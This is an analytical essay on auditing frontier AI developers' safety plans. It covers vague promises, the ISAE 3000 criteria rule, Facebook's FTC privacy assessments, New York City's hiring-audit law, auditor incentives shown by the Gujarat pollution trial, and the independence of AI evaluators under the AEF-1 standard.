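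The obvious remedy is a law that gives inspectors the right to access models and the time to test them. Rubio-Licht argues that a developer whose model fails should also have to fix it or keep it off the market. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including agreed measurements and a duty for companies to correct what the testers find. This applies to government testers as well as private auditors, and developers currently have no duty to correct what the UK institute or the US centre finds.

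## Whether an audit can be strong when the company writes the standard

A clearinghouse could assign a company an auditor with no reason to please it, and the audit could still achieve little if the auditor had only the company's own loose promises to judge it by. Critics of compliance audits make this point with a circularity argument:

1. A compliance audit can demand no more of a company than its safety plan does.
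2. The company writes the plan and can make it vague.
3. An auditor cannot find that a company broke a vague promise.
4. So a company can make sure it passes by writing a vague plan, however well or badly it handles the risk.

Suppose the invented company from earlier develops a new model that scores 70% on the virology test, and the filters block only 88% of dangerous requests. The company releases it anyway. What the auditor can report depends on how the company worded its plan.

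| Wording of the promise | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|
| "We will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a model with significant biological capabilities." | The company applied filters and judged them appropriate. No deviation. |
| "Before we release a model that scores above 50% on our virology test, we will show that our filters block at least 95% of dangerous requests." | The model scored 70% and the filters blocked 88%. The company broke its promise. |

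Real plans contain both specific and vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a threshold in Google DeepMind's plan for AI that speeds up AI research. The older version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The newer one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so an auditor would have to choose both the rate and the period. NYU Stern quotes another company's promise that "we may also solicit external expert input", which the company would keep even if it never consulted an outsider.

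The third premise is a little too strong. A company with no filters at all would struggle to call its safeguards appropriate, so even a vague promise rules out the worst conduct. An auditor can also report facts without finding a breach. If the auditor reports that the filters blocked 88% of dangerous requests, readers can decide for themselves whether that was appropriate. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that auditors can hold a company to account without firm public promises by verifying what it does. But this only works if the auditor examines more than the plan and the public can read the details.

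### Why better audits can lead to vaguer plans

Companies can also rewrite their plans in vaguer terms once they know an auditor is coming. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of breaking a precise promise in a given year, and the penalty is $1 million. If the authorities detect 20% of breaches, the promise has an expected cost of $20,000 a year (10% × 20% × $1 million). If yearly audits raise the detection rate to 80%, the expected cost rises to $80,000, while a vague promise still costs nothing.

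Suppose the precise wording also earns the company $50,000 a year from customers who value firm commitments. The precise promise then leaves the company $30,000 better off without audits but $30,000 worse off with them, so audits give it a good reason to choose a vaguer word, such as "appropriate".

Legislators would prefer the company to take more care. If it cut its chance of a breach to 2%, the expected cost with audits would fall to $16,000. On these numbers, keeping the precise promise is cheaper than rewriting the sentence only if the extra care costs less than $34,000 a year.

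These sums are tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a public scandal could cost far more than the fine. If a detected breach cost the company $50 million in lost business, audits would raise the expected cost of the precise promise from $1 million to $4 million. Higher stakes give the company more reason to take care, but also to make its promises vague. The first audits under Illinois law are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet which effect will be larger.

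### How much of today's plans an auditor could check

Stelling and colleagues, working at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published plans of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and how it governs the whole process. A plan scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

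SaferAI's scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The Future of Life Institute published newer grades in its July 2026 index, which has a separate section on safety plans. The table shows the five companies that appear in both studies and have published plans. The percentages are from SaferAI's study.

| Company | Institute's grade for the plan, July 2026 | Overall score, December 2025 | Score for risk analysis | Score for governance |
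|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Meta | C- | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| xAI | D | 16% | 21% | 16% |

The institute also graded four companies that had no published plan. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

The two studies are not independent of each other. The institute borrowed SaferAI's four headings and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. Both studies are somewhat out of date, since SaferAI scored Anthropic's plan from May 2025 and the institute's evidence predates the latest revisions.

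In SaferAI's study, 10 of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. A compliance auditor could therefore often check whether the right person approved a release, but rarely whether the remaining risk was within the company's own limit. The plans are also more specific about security against theft than about safeguards against misuse.

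The institute's reviewers similarly found that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that Meta had not disclosed some of its own. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Low scores do not prove that a company is careless, because SaferAI scored only what the plans contain. A company with good private practices and a short plan would do badly. A company could score well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the plan of G42, which came third. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, because the older industries had decades to develop their methods.

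Some of the vagueness reflects real ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update published that November, notes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to what a model can do. SaferAI's figures fit this explanation. A plan that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 75% for governance, but only 39% for risk analysis. Companies could improve their governance by copying each other, but nobody has yet written a good account of acceptable risk for them to copy. This is a reason to leave a number out of a plan, but not to write "may consider" or fail to name who decides.

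### Limits on how vague a plan can be

Defenders of compliance audits reply to the circularity argument, in part, that the law already restricts what a company can leave out of its plan. California and Illinois each require a plan to cover ten topics, so a developer cannot leave out safeguards, for example. But it can still address each topic vaguely, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own plan under California's law. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to give the EU's AI Office a plan that meets specified risk-management criteria.

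A duty not to mislead the public can cover some of what a vague plan leaves out. The invented company might pass an audit of a plan that promises only "appropriate safeguards." But if it also told customers that its filters stopped nearly every dangerous request, an auditor in Illinois could compare that claim with the 88% result. The duty is less useful against a cautious company, which can protect itself by making few claims.

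Reputation may help too. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. A low grade for vague wording could embarrass a company into a firmer promise, though several years of published ratings have not stopped leading developers from loosening their plans.

#### The accountants' rule

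The most direct reply to this argument comes from accounting. Under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international assurance standard, an accountant has to judge the criteria before judging the company. Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a glossary for auditors, explains that an accountant cannot accept the work without suitable criteria. Established criteria are presumed to be suitable, but there is no such presumption for criteria that a company wrote for itself.

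The standard lists five characteristics that suitable criteria must have, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, gives definitions of them. Applied to the invented company's two promises, they would give roughly these results:

| Characteristic | What it requires | "Appropriate safeguards" | "Block at least 95%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusion helps its readers make decisions | Weak, since readers learn only that the company was satisfied | Good, since readers learn how well the filters work |
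| Completeness | No missing factor could change the conclusion | Impossible to tell | Doubtful, since the promise ignores people who keep trying |
| Reliability | Similarly qualified auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | Fails | Passes, if the plan also fixes the test |
| Neutrality | The conclusion is free from bias | Fails if the company decides what is appropriate | Doubtful, since the company chose the test and the number |
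| Understandability | The conclusion is clear | Fails | Passes |

The precise promise does much better but does not pass easily. An auditor who applied the rule strictly would have to ask whether the company had chosen an easy test, which is close to asking whether the safeguard is adequate. Compliance and adequacy audits are therefore less distinct than the circularity argument assumes.

The rule could also give companies less reason to be vague. If every auditor refused to work with a vague plan, a company that wrote one could not get the audit that the law requires. Illinois penalises companies that skip the audit, so writing a vague plan would expose the company to a penalty.

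However, Illinois does not name ISAE 3000, and an auditor from an evaluation group might never have worked under it. Accountants also disagree about how strictly to apply such rules. *SAAEPS 1*, guidance from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, is meant to help practitioners decide whether the criteria for a sustainability report are suitable and whether the engagement has a "rational purpose". A company that wants a lenient audit may be able to find an accountant who applies the rules loosely.

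### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tried a similar arrangement with Facebook. In 2012 it settled charges that the company had misled users about who could see their information. The settlement, called a consent order, required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years. FTC officials told the public that auditors would make sure the company kept its commitments.

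Gray (2018) points out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that the order only required Facebook's privacy programme to be "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks. In a letter to the FTC, which the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained through a records request, Facebook described its programme as "defined by nine assertions" that 61 controls supported. Facebook's management wrote the assertions, and the accounting firm PwC assessed the company against them.

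PwC gave Facebook a favourable opinion three times. Its 2017 report found that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016, within the period that the assessments covered. The estimated number of users affected reached 87 million.

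Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, thinks the method made such a failure likely. Management asserted that it had a reasonable programme, and the assessor relied on that assertion to certify it. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this sort of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. FTC cases usually involve problems that a company has overlooked and so cannot include in its assertions. Google's assessments under a similar order had only seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

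Gray worked from heavily redacted reports and could not be sure which professional standards the assessors had followed. The assessors did claim in the reports to follow the rules of American and international standard-setters, so professional rules on criteria did not guarantee a demanding assessment.

PwC, working from Facebook's own criteria, found a real weakness and still gave a favourable overall opinion. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, contained a warning about phone makers and other device manufacturers. Facebook had given PwC little evidence that it checked what these companies told it before they got access to users' data.

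#### What changed after 2019

In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* alleged that Facebook had misrepresented users' control over their data, misrepresented what it shared with outside developers, and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty. The case gives some support to the argument about duties not to mislead, since two of the three allegations depended on such a duty.

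The new order also changed the assessments. It set detailed minimum requirements for the programme, such as a privacy review of every new or modified product. The FTC (2019) announced that the assessor would have to gather facts, sample and test for itself, and could not rely primarily on management's assertions. Only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board could approve or remove the assessor, according to an FTC fact sheet.

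The first report by the new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, covered the six months to April 2021 and reached different results. It found the main foundations in place but also "gaps and weaknesses" that would take substantial further work. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, said the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's privacy programme. But in 2023 the FTC alleged that the gaps Protiviti had found posed substantial risks to the public, and it proposed a stricter order.

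The FTC changed the criteria, the evidence and the power to remove the assessor at the same time. Protiviti was also examining a programme that Facebook had only just rebuilt, and an assessor would expect to find gaps at that stage. The case shows that an assessment under stricter terms can find problems that one under weaker terms may miss, but not how much of the difference came from who wrote the standard.

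#### Audit-washing without a lie

Critics would call the earlier assessments audit-washing, but the assessments could mislead readers without anyone lying. PwC could sincerely believe that Facebook's controls matched management's assertions. Readers who saw a large accounting firm's name and the words "sufficient effectiveness" could easily conclude that the firm had checked whether their data was safe. The public versions were too heavily redacted for most people to find out otherwise.

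IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* attributes the confusion partly to vocabulary. An audit measures a company against predefined criteria, whereas an assessment of this kind certifies that the company met a standard it had set for itself. Gray adds that people may share more personal information if they believe the FTC is protecting them. If so, a weak check can leave people worse off than no check. A hospital choosing an AI model could likewise trust the developer too much after reading that it had "substantially complied" with a plan the hospital had never read.

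### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City avoided the circularity problem by writing the standard itself. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, these employers have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties start at $500, according to Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, a reference page from a company in the bias-audit business.

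The city's standard is precise but narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers complied with the law, says the audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender, meaning whether a tool favours some racial or gender groups over others. A tool that screened out disabled applicants could still get a good result. The study avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because it suggests a broader test than the one performed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that the law appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change how employers behave.

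Enforcement was poor as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the responsible city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city rarely looked for violations on its own initiative and did not review the bias audits adequately. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

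So a standard from outside the company does not guarantee a strong audit. New York's experience also shows a problem that the circularity argument does not include. An employer has to decide whether the law covers its software, and if it wrongly decides that the law does not, it never hires an auditor who could correct the mistake. AI developers similarly choose which models, and which of their several documents, fall under the plan they have to follow.

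### What to demand of the criteria

An audit standard could close many of these gaps while still letting companies write their own plans. The auditor would first ask, for each promise about severe risk, whether another competent auditor with the same evidence would probably reach the same conclusion about whether the company kept it. If not, the auditor would report the promise as impossible to check and not count it as kept. New York bill S10373 already contains a similar provision. Publishing a result such as "14 of 40 promises were too vague to assess" would give the company a reason to rewrite the vague ones.

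To pass this test, a promise needs to state what triggers it, what the company will then do and by when, who decides, and which records will show that the company did it. When nobody knows how to set a sensible threshold, the company can promise a procedure instead, such as writing down before each round of tests which results would make it delay a release. An auditor can check the date on that document even if experts disagree about the threshold.

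A precise promise can still be weak. For example, a company could promise to block 5% of dangerous requests and do so every year. The standard therefore needs a minimum that the company did not write. SaferAI's composite plan, which takes the best score any company achieved on each criterion, could be a starting point. It would score 54%, three times the median, and every part of it already exists in some company's plan. Regulators could require those clauses without waiting for new science, although they would still lack a good rule for how much risk is acceptable.

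The auditor should also check which models and decisions the company left outside the plan, and judge each decision against the version of the plan in force at the time. Otherwise the company could get a clean result by declaring a model out of scope or changing the plan afterwards.

The opinion should state who wrote the criteria and whether the auditor assessed their adequacy. A company would find it much harder to advertise with "The company followed its own plan, which we did not assess for adequacy" than with "The company passed an independent audit".

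## Whether auditors stay honest when the company chooses and pays them

Precise criteria do little good if the auditor has a reason not to apply them. Illinois bars developers from tying the auditor's fee to the result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire someone else next year. Researchers have studied how the threat of being replaced affects pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and financial auditors, and much of what they found is discouraging.

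### The auditor's incentive

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it plainly or soften it. Softening pays when the future fees that honesty puts at risk are worth more than the expected cost of getting caught:

r × F > c × L

Here r is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, and F is the profit the auditor expects from that client in later years. The chance that someone discovers the softened finding is c, and L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and business from other clients.

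Suppose the invented company's auditor finds that the filters block 88% of dangerous requests, not the promised 95%. The auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from the audit and hopes to keep the client for five more years, so F is $1.5 million. Reporting the 88% would raise the chance of dismissal from 10% to 50%, so r is 40%, and honesty would cost the auditor $600,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $4 million, softening would cost only $200,000 on average.

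| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of softening | What pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the auditor | 40% × $1.5 million = $600,000 | 5% × $4 million = $200,000 | Softening |
| The same, with the penalty doubled | $600,000 | 5% × $8 million = $400,000 | Softening |
| The same, but inspectors recheck 20% of findings | $600,000 | 24% × $4 million = $960,000 | Honesty |
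| A public body assigns the auditor | $0 | $200,000 | Honesty |
| A public body assigns the auditor, who also hopes for $1 million in consulting profit from the company | 40% × $1 million = $400,000 | $200,000 | Softening |

If a recheck always exposes a softened finding, as in the third row, the chance of discovery rises from 5% to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.80).

Doubling the penalty fails in this example because the auditor so rarely gets caught. The chance of getting caught may also be low in real AI audits. If a weak filter goes two years without a serious attack, nobody learns that the auditor overstated how well it works.

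Assigning an auditor to the company removes the threat of dismissal, but it doesn't ensure that the auditor does the work. If skipping the filter tests saved $250,000, an assigned auditor would still gain by skipping them, since the expected cost of getting caught is $200,000. A higher fee would not help on its own, because the auditor could keep the extra money and still skip them. With rechecks, skipping the tests would cost the auditor $960,000 on average. Setting the fee in advance also stops the company from paying extra for a more favorable report. The fee has to be high enough that an honest auditor does not lose money.

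### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tried all of these measures together in a two-year randomised trial. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

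Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
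- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this type themselves.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter got $700.

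The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

| Result near the end of the trial | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as legal over those that were legal on recheck | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
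| Airborne-particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit on recheck | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of particle readings as over the limit, but 59% were over it in the rechecks. The auditors appear to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they would look suspicious.

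Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. Changing the incentives in Gujarat removed most of the false reporting, though not all of it. That result is less pessimistic than research by Max Bazerman and co-authors, cited by Duflo and colleagues, which suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The remaining false reporting could be due to unconscious bias or ordinary cheating.

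About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

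#### How far the result applies to AI

The trial tested the measures as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give hints about the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants that had hired them, which suggests that rechecks help even when the company keeps its choice of auditor.

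A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than most findings about an AI company. A second team could rerun a filter test on the same version of the model or check the date on a signature, but whether safeguards were sufficient is a judgement on which two honest auditors might disagree. An accuracy bonus for such judgements might reward auditors for guessing what the inspectors think.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful, while very few organisations can examine a frontier AI developer. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants often, and had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the trial. A $1 million fine would deter a large AI developer much less than disconnection would deter a plant, so more honest audits might not change the developer's conduct as much.

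The evidence about Gujarat's old audit system probably applies best to AI safety audits. That system already had qualified auditors, a limit on how long they could serve one client, and a threat to remove their certificates. Audit firms had to leave a plant after three years, but they still wanted a reputation for leniency because the next plant was also looking for a lenient auditor.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

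Credit rating agencies have a similar problem to Gujarat's auditors, though the agencies are large and famous and the auditors were small firms doing cheap work. Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds, and a better rating lets them borrow at lower interest rates.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of this market. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments that bundle many loans or bonds together. The agency's surveillance team judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more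 business at stake. Both findings fit the inequality, in which a larger F makes softening more attractive, although neither study used random assignment of agencies.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would collect their fees up front. That makes it harder for a company to collect several opinions and pay only for the one it likes. But the company can still choose a different agency next time, and the Illinois rule on fees has the same gap.

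American accounting went through a larger reform after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

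The reform changes three of the four terms in the inequality. Investigations raise the chance of getting caught, fines and bans raise the penalty, and the limits on consulting reduce the future profit at stake. But the company still picks its auditor, so an auditor can lose the client by reporting honestly. Duflo and colleagues cite the act to support their claim that no enacted reform they knew of had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. That seems a little harsh, given their own tentative evidence that rechecks improve the work of hired auditors. A board like the PCAOB can probably do a good deal if it inspects often and punishes the violations it finds. Gujarat's threat to remove certificates did little because the regulator seldom looked closely at the reports.

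### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the auditee-pays model argue that an auditor's good name is worth more than any one client, because companies have no reason to buy reports that nobody believes. Duflo and colleagues partly agree. They found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even under the old system. They also think reputation works better in markets with only a few large auditors, each of which has more to lose.

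Frontier AI looks like such a market. A Big Four firm caught covering for an AI developer could lose clients in every industry, and an evaluation group like METR has little to offer besides its credibility. In the example above, an auditor facing the original 5% chance of discovery would be better off staying honest if L were above $12 million, which is a small sum for a global accounting firm.

The risk of losing their reputation does not always keep auditors honest. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a valuable reputation to lose, but it collapsed in 2002. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even a very concentrated market does not reliably keep reporting honest without a regulator. One reason may be that the partner who manages a client has more to gain from keeping that client than the firm as a whole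 does. The risk to reputation also gives little protection when a softened finding is likely to stay hidden.

Liability has the same weakness, and it also cannot take more from an auditor than the auditor has, apart from any insurance. If a small evaluation firm is worth $4 million, a possible judgement of $1 billion does not deter it much more than one of $4 million. The FRONTIER Act's legal protection for licensed verifiers would weaken the deterrent further.

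Generous pay can also give auditors more to lose if they are caught being dishonest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. Good pay, reputation and liability can do little to keep auditors honest unless someone checks their work.

### What AI evaluators depend on

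Some of the best-known AI evaluators do not sell audits. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. This removes the audit fee as a possible source of bias, but an evaluator can still have reasons to please donors, future employers or the companies that control access to the models.

#### Donors

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Many members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has long worried about AI. Some of the billionaires behind that funding have also invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental inspector funded by a charity with similar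 ties to BP and Shell.

The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but it is weaker evidence of bias. Bak-Coleman's map shows who is connected to whom, not that a donor changed a finding. It is also unclear which results these donors would favor. Reassuring results would help their investments, but donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may find alarming results more persuasive. An evaluator could reduce both worries by publishing the names of its large donors, their stakes in AI companies, and the share of its budget each provides.

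Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small for the demand. An evaluator that loses a grant may have to start charging the companies it examines.

#### Jobs

Staff move in both directions between developers and evaluators. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Guidelight, a Forum member whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

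Some ties between auditors and AI companies are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials point out that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to evaluate its models.

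That last argument is a good reason to let former employees evaluate, but it does not cover people who hope to become employees. Suppose a job at the developer would be worth an extra $1 million to an evaluator over several years, and a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer from 30% to 5%. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator $250,000 on average, even if their organisation has never taken money from the industry.

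#### Access

Private evaluators depend on developers' cooperation, just as the government institutes do. If a harsh report made a company less willing to cooperate, METR would lose the chance to do the work it exists for.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research describing how researchers who rely on a company's models or computing may avoid findings that could lose them their access, even if nobody threatens them. Adan and colleagues therefore count an evaluator as independent only if it can choose what to examine without the provider's approval, publish freely, continue its work from one model release to the next, and attack a system without risking its access.

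They applied this test to twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them were at most partially independent. Most of these projects measured things like how well models handle African languages, so they are only loosely comparable to an audit of a developer's safety plan. But frontier evaluators are in much the same position when they test unreleased models, because only the developer can provide access to them.

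### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has written its own rules for such relationships. AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, came out on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the evaluation nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum. It includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results.

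AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible evaluator needs:

- at least the ability to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally access to its inner workings;
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results.

Its independence rules bar the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of that company holds in the evaluator. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

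#### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum got in touch and pointed to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman was not persuaded, and argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard leaves out conflicts of interest that medical journals and scientific societies have covered for years.

The strongest criticism is that the word "simultaneously" limits the checklist's employment question to current jobs, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, has authors declare relevant interests from the previous 48 months. In one case Bak-Coleman cites, a person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. In another, a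 researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and its checklist did not mention the earlier job.

METR disclosed the job talks itself, in the section that Bak-Coleman cites. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers such talks, although none of its specific questions does. But a standard also has to work for careless evaluators, who may disclose only what the checklist requires. METR's policy sets a better test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many people would if they knew that an assessor was negotiating a salary with the company.

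Another criticism is that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the work. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's influence would probably make an assessor harsher, but that would not make the assessment more reliable. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competitor join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

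Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 gives too little attention to relatives and to donors' investments, and that it cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. Redrafting would hardly fix the last problem, because evaluators can disclose that they hope to return, but a checklist they fill in cannot oblige a developer to invite them back.

#### The Forum's later conditions

In September 2026 several AI chief executives called for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that no frontier AI company, including rivals of the one being evaluated, should own or govern such an evaluator. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire might still be acceptable. The letter also rules out other significant business with frontier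 companies and any payment that depends on the findings. It would have each company embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which makes it harder for one lenient evaluator to determine the overall assessment.

The letter leaves the choice of evaluator with the company. A developer could meet every condition in it and still stop inviting evaluators whose reports are damaging.

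### Rules for appointing and paying auditors

The main ways to pay for an audit leave different reasons to please the company:

| Who pays? | Who chooses the auditor? | Example | What could still make the auditor lenient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Illinois's SB 315 | Hope of another contract |
| Donors | The evaluator and the company, by agreement | METR | Future access, jobs and donors' interests |
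| People who rely on the result | Those people | Credit ratings paid for by investors | Little, but too few people may pay |
| A pooled fund | An outside body | The Gujarat trial | Bribes, jobs and other business |

The Gujarat model has the best evidence behind it. A public body, or a clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would assign each developer a qualified auditor at random. The assignment should last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex clients, because an auditor needs time to learn how the client works. A developer could ask the public body to replace an auditor for incompetence or a leak, but could not dismiss one itself.

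If there are too few auditors for a meaningful random draw, the developer could propose an auditor, with a regulator having to approve both the choice and any dismissal. The FTC adopted a similar rule for Facebook in 2019. This weaker rule reduces the threat of dismissal, but the developer can still propose the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

Developers should pay into a common fund, which then pays each auditor a fee set in advance. Tech Policy Press proposes such a pool and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start it. As with Hassabis's standards body, though, the companies might share an interest in lenient examiners, so it would be safer for a public body to hold the money. That body should base the fee on the cost of the work, since the audits in Gujarat were cheap partly because auditors weren't taking the measurements.

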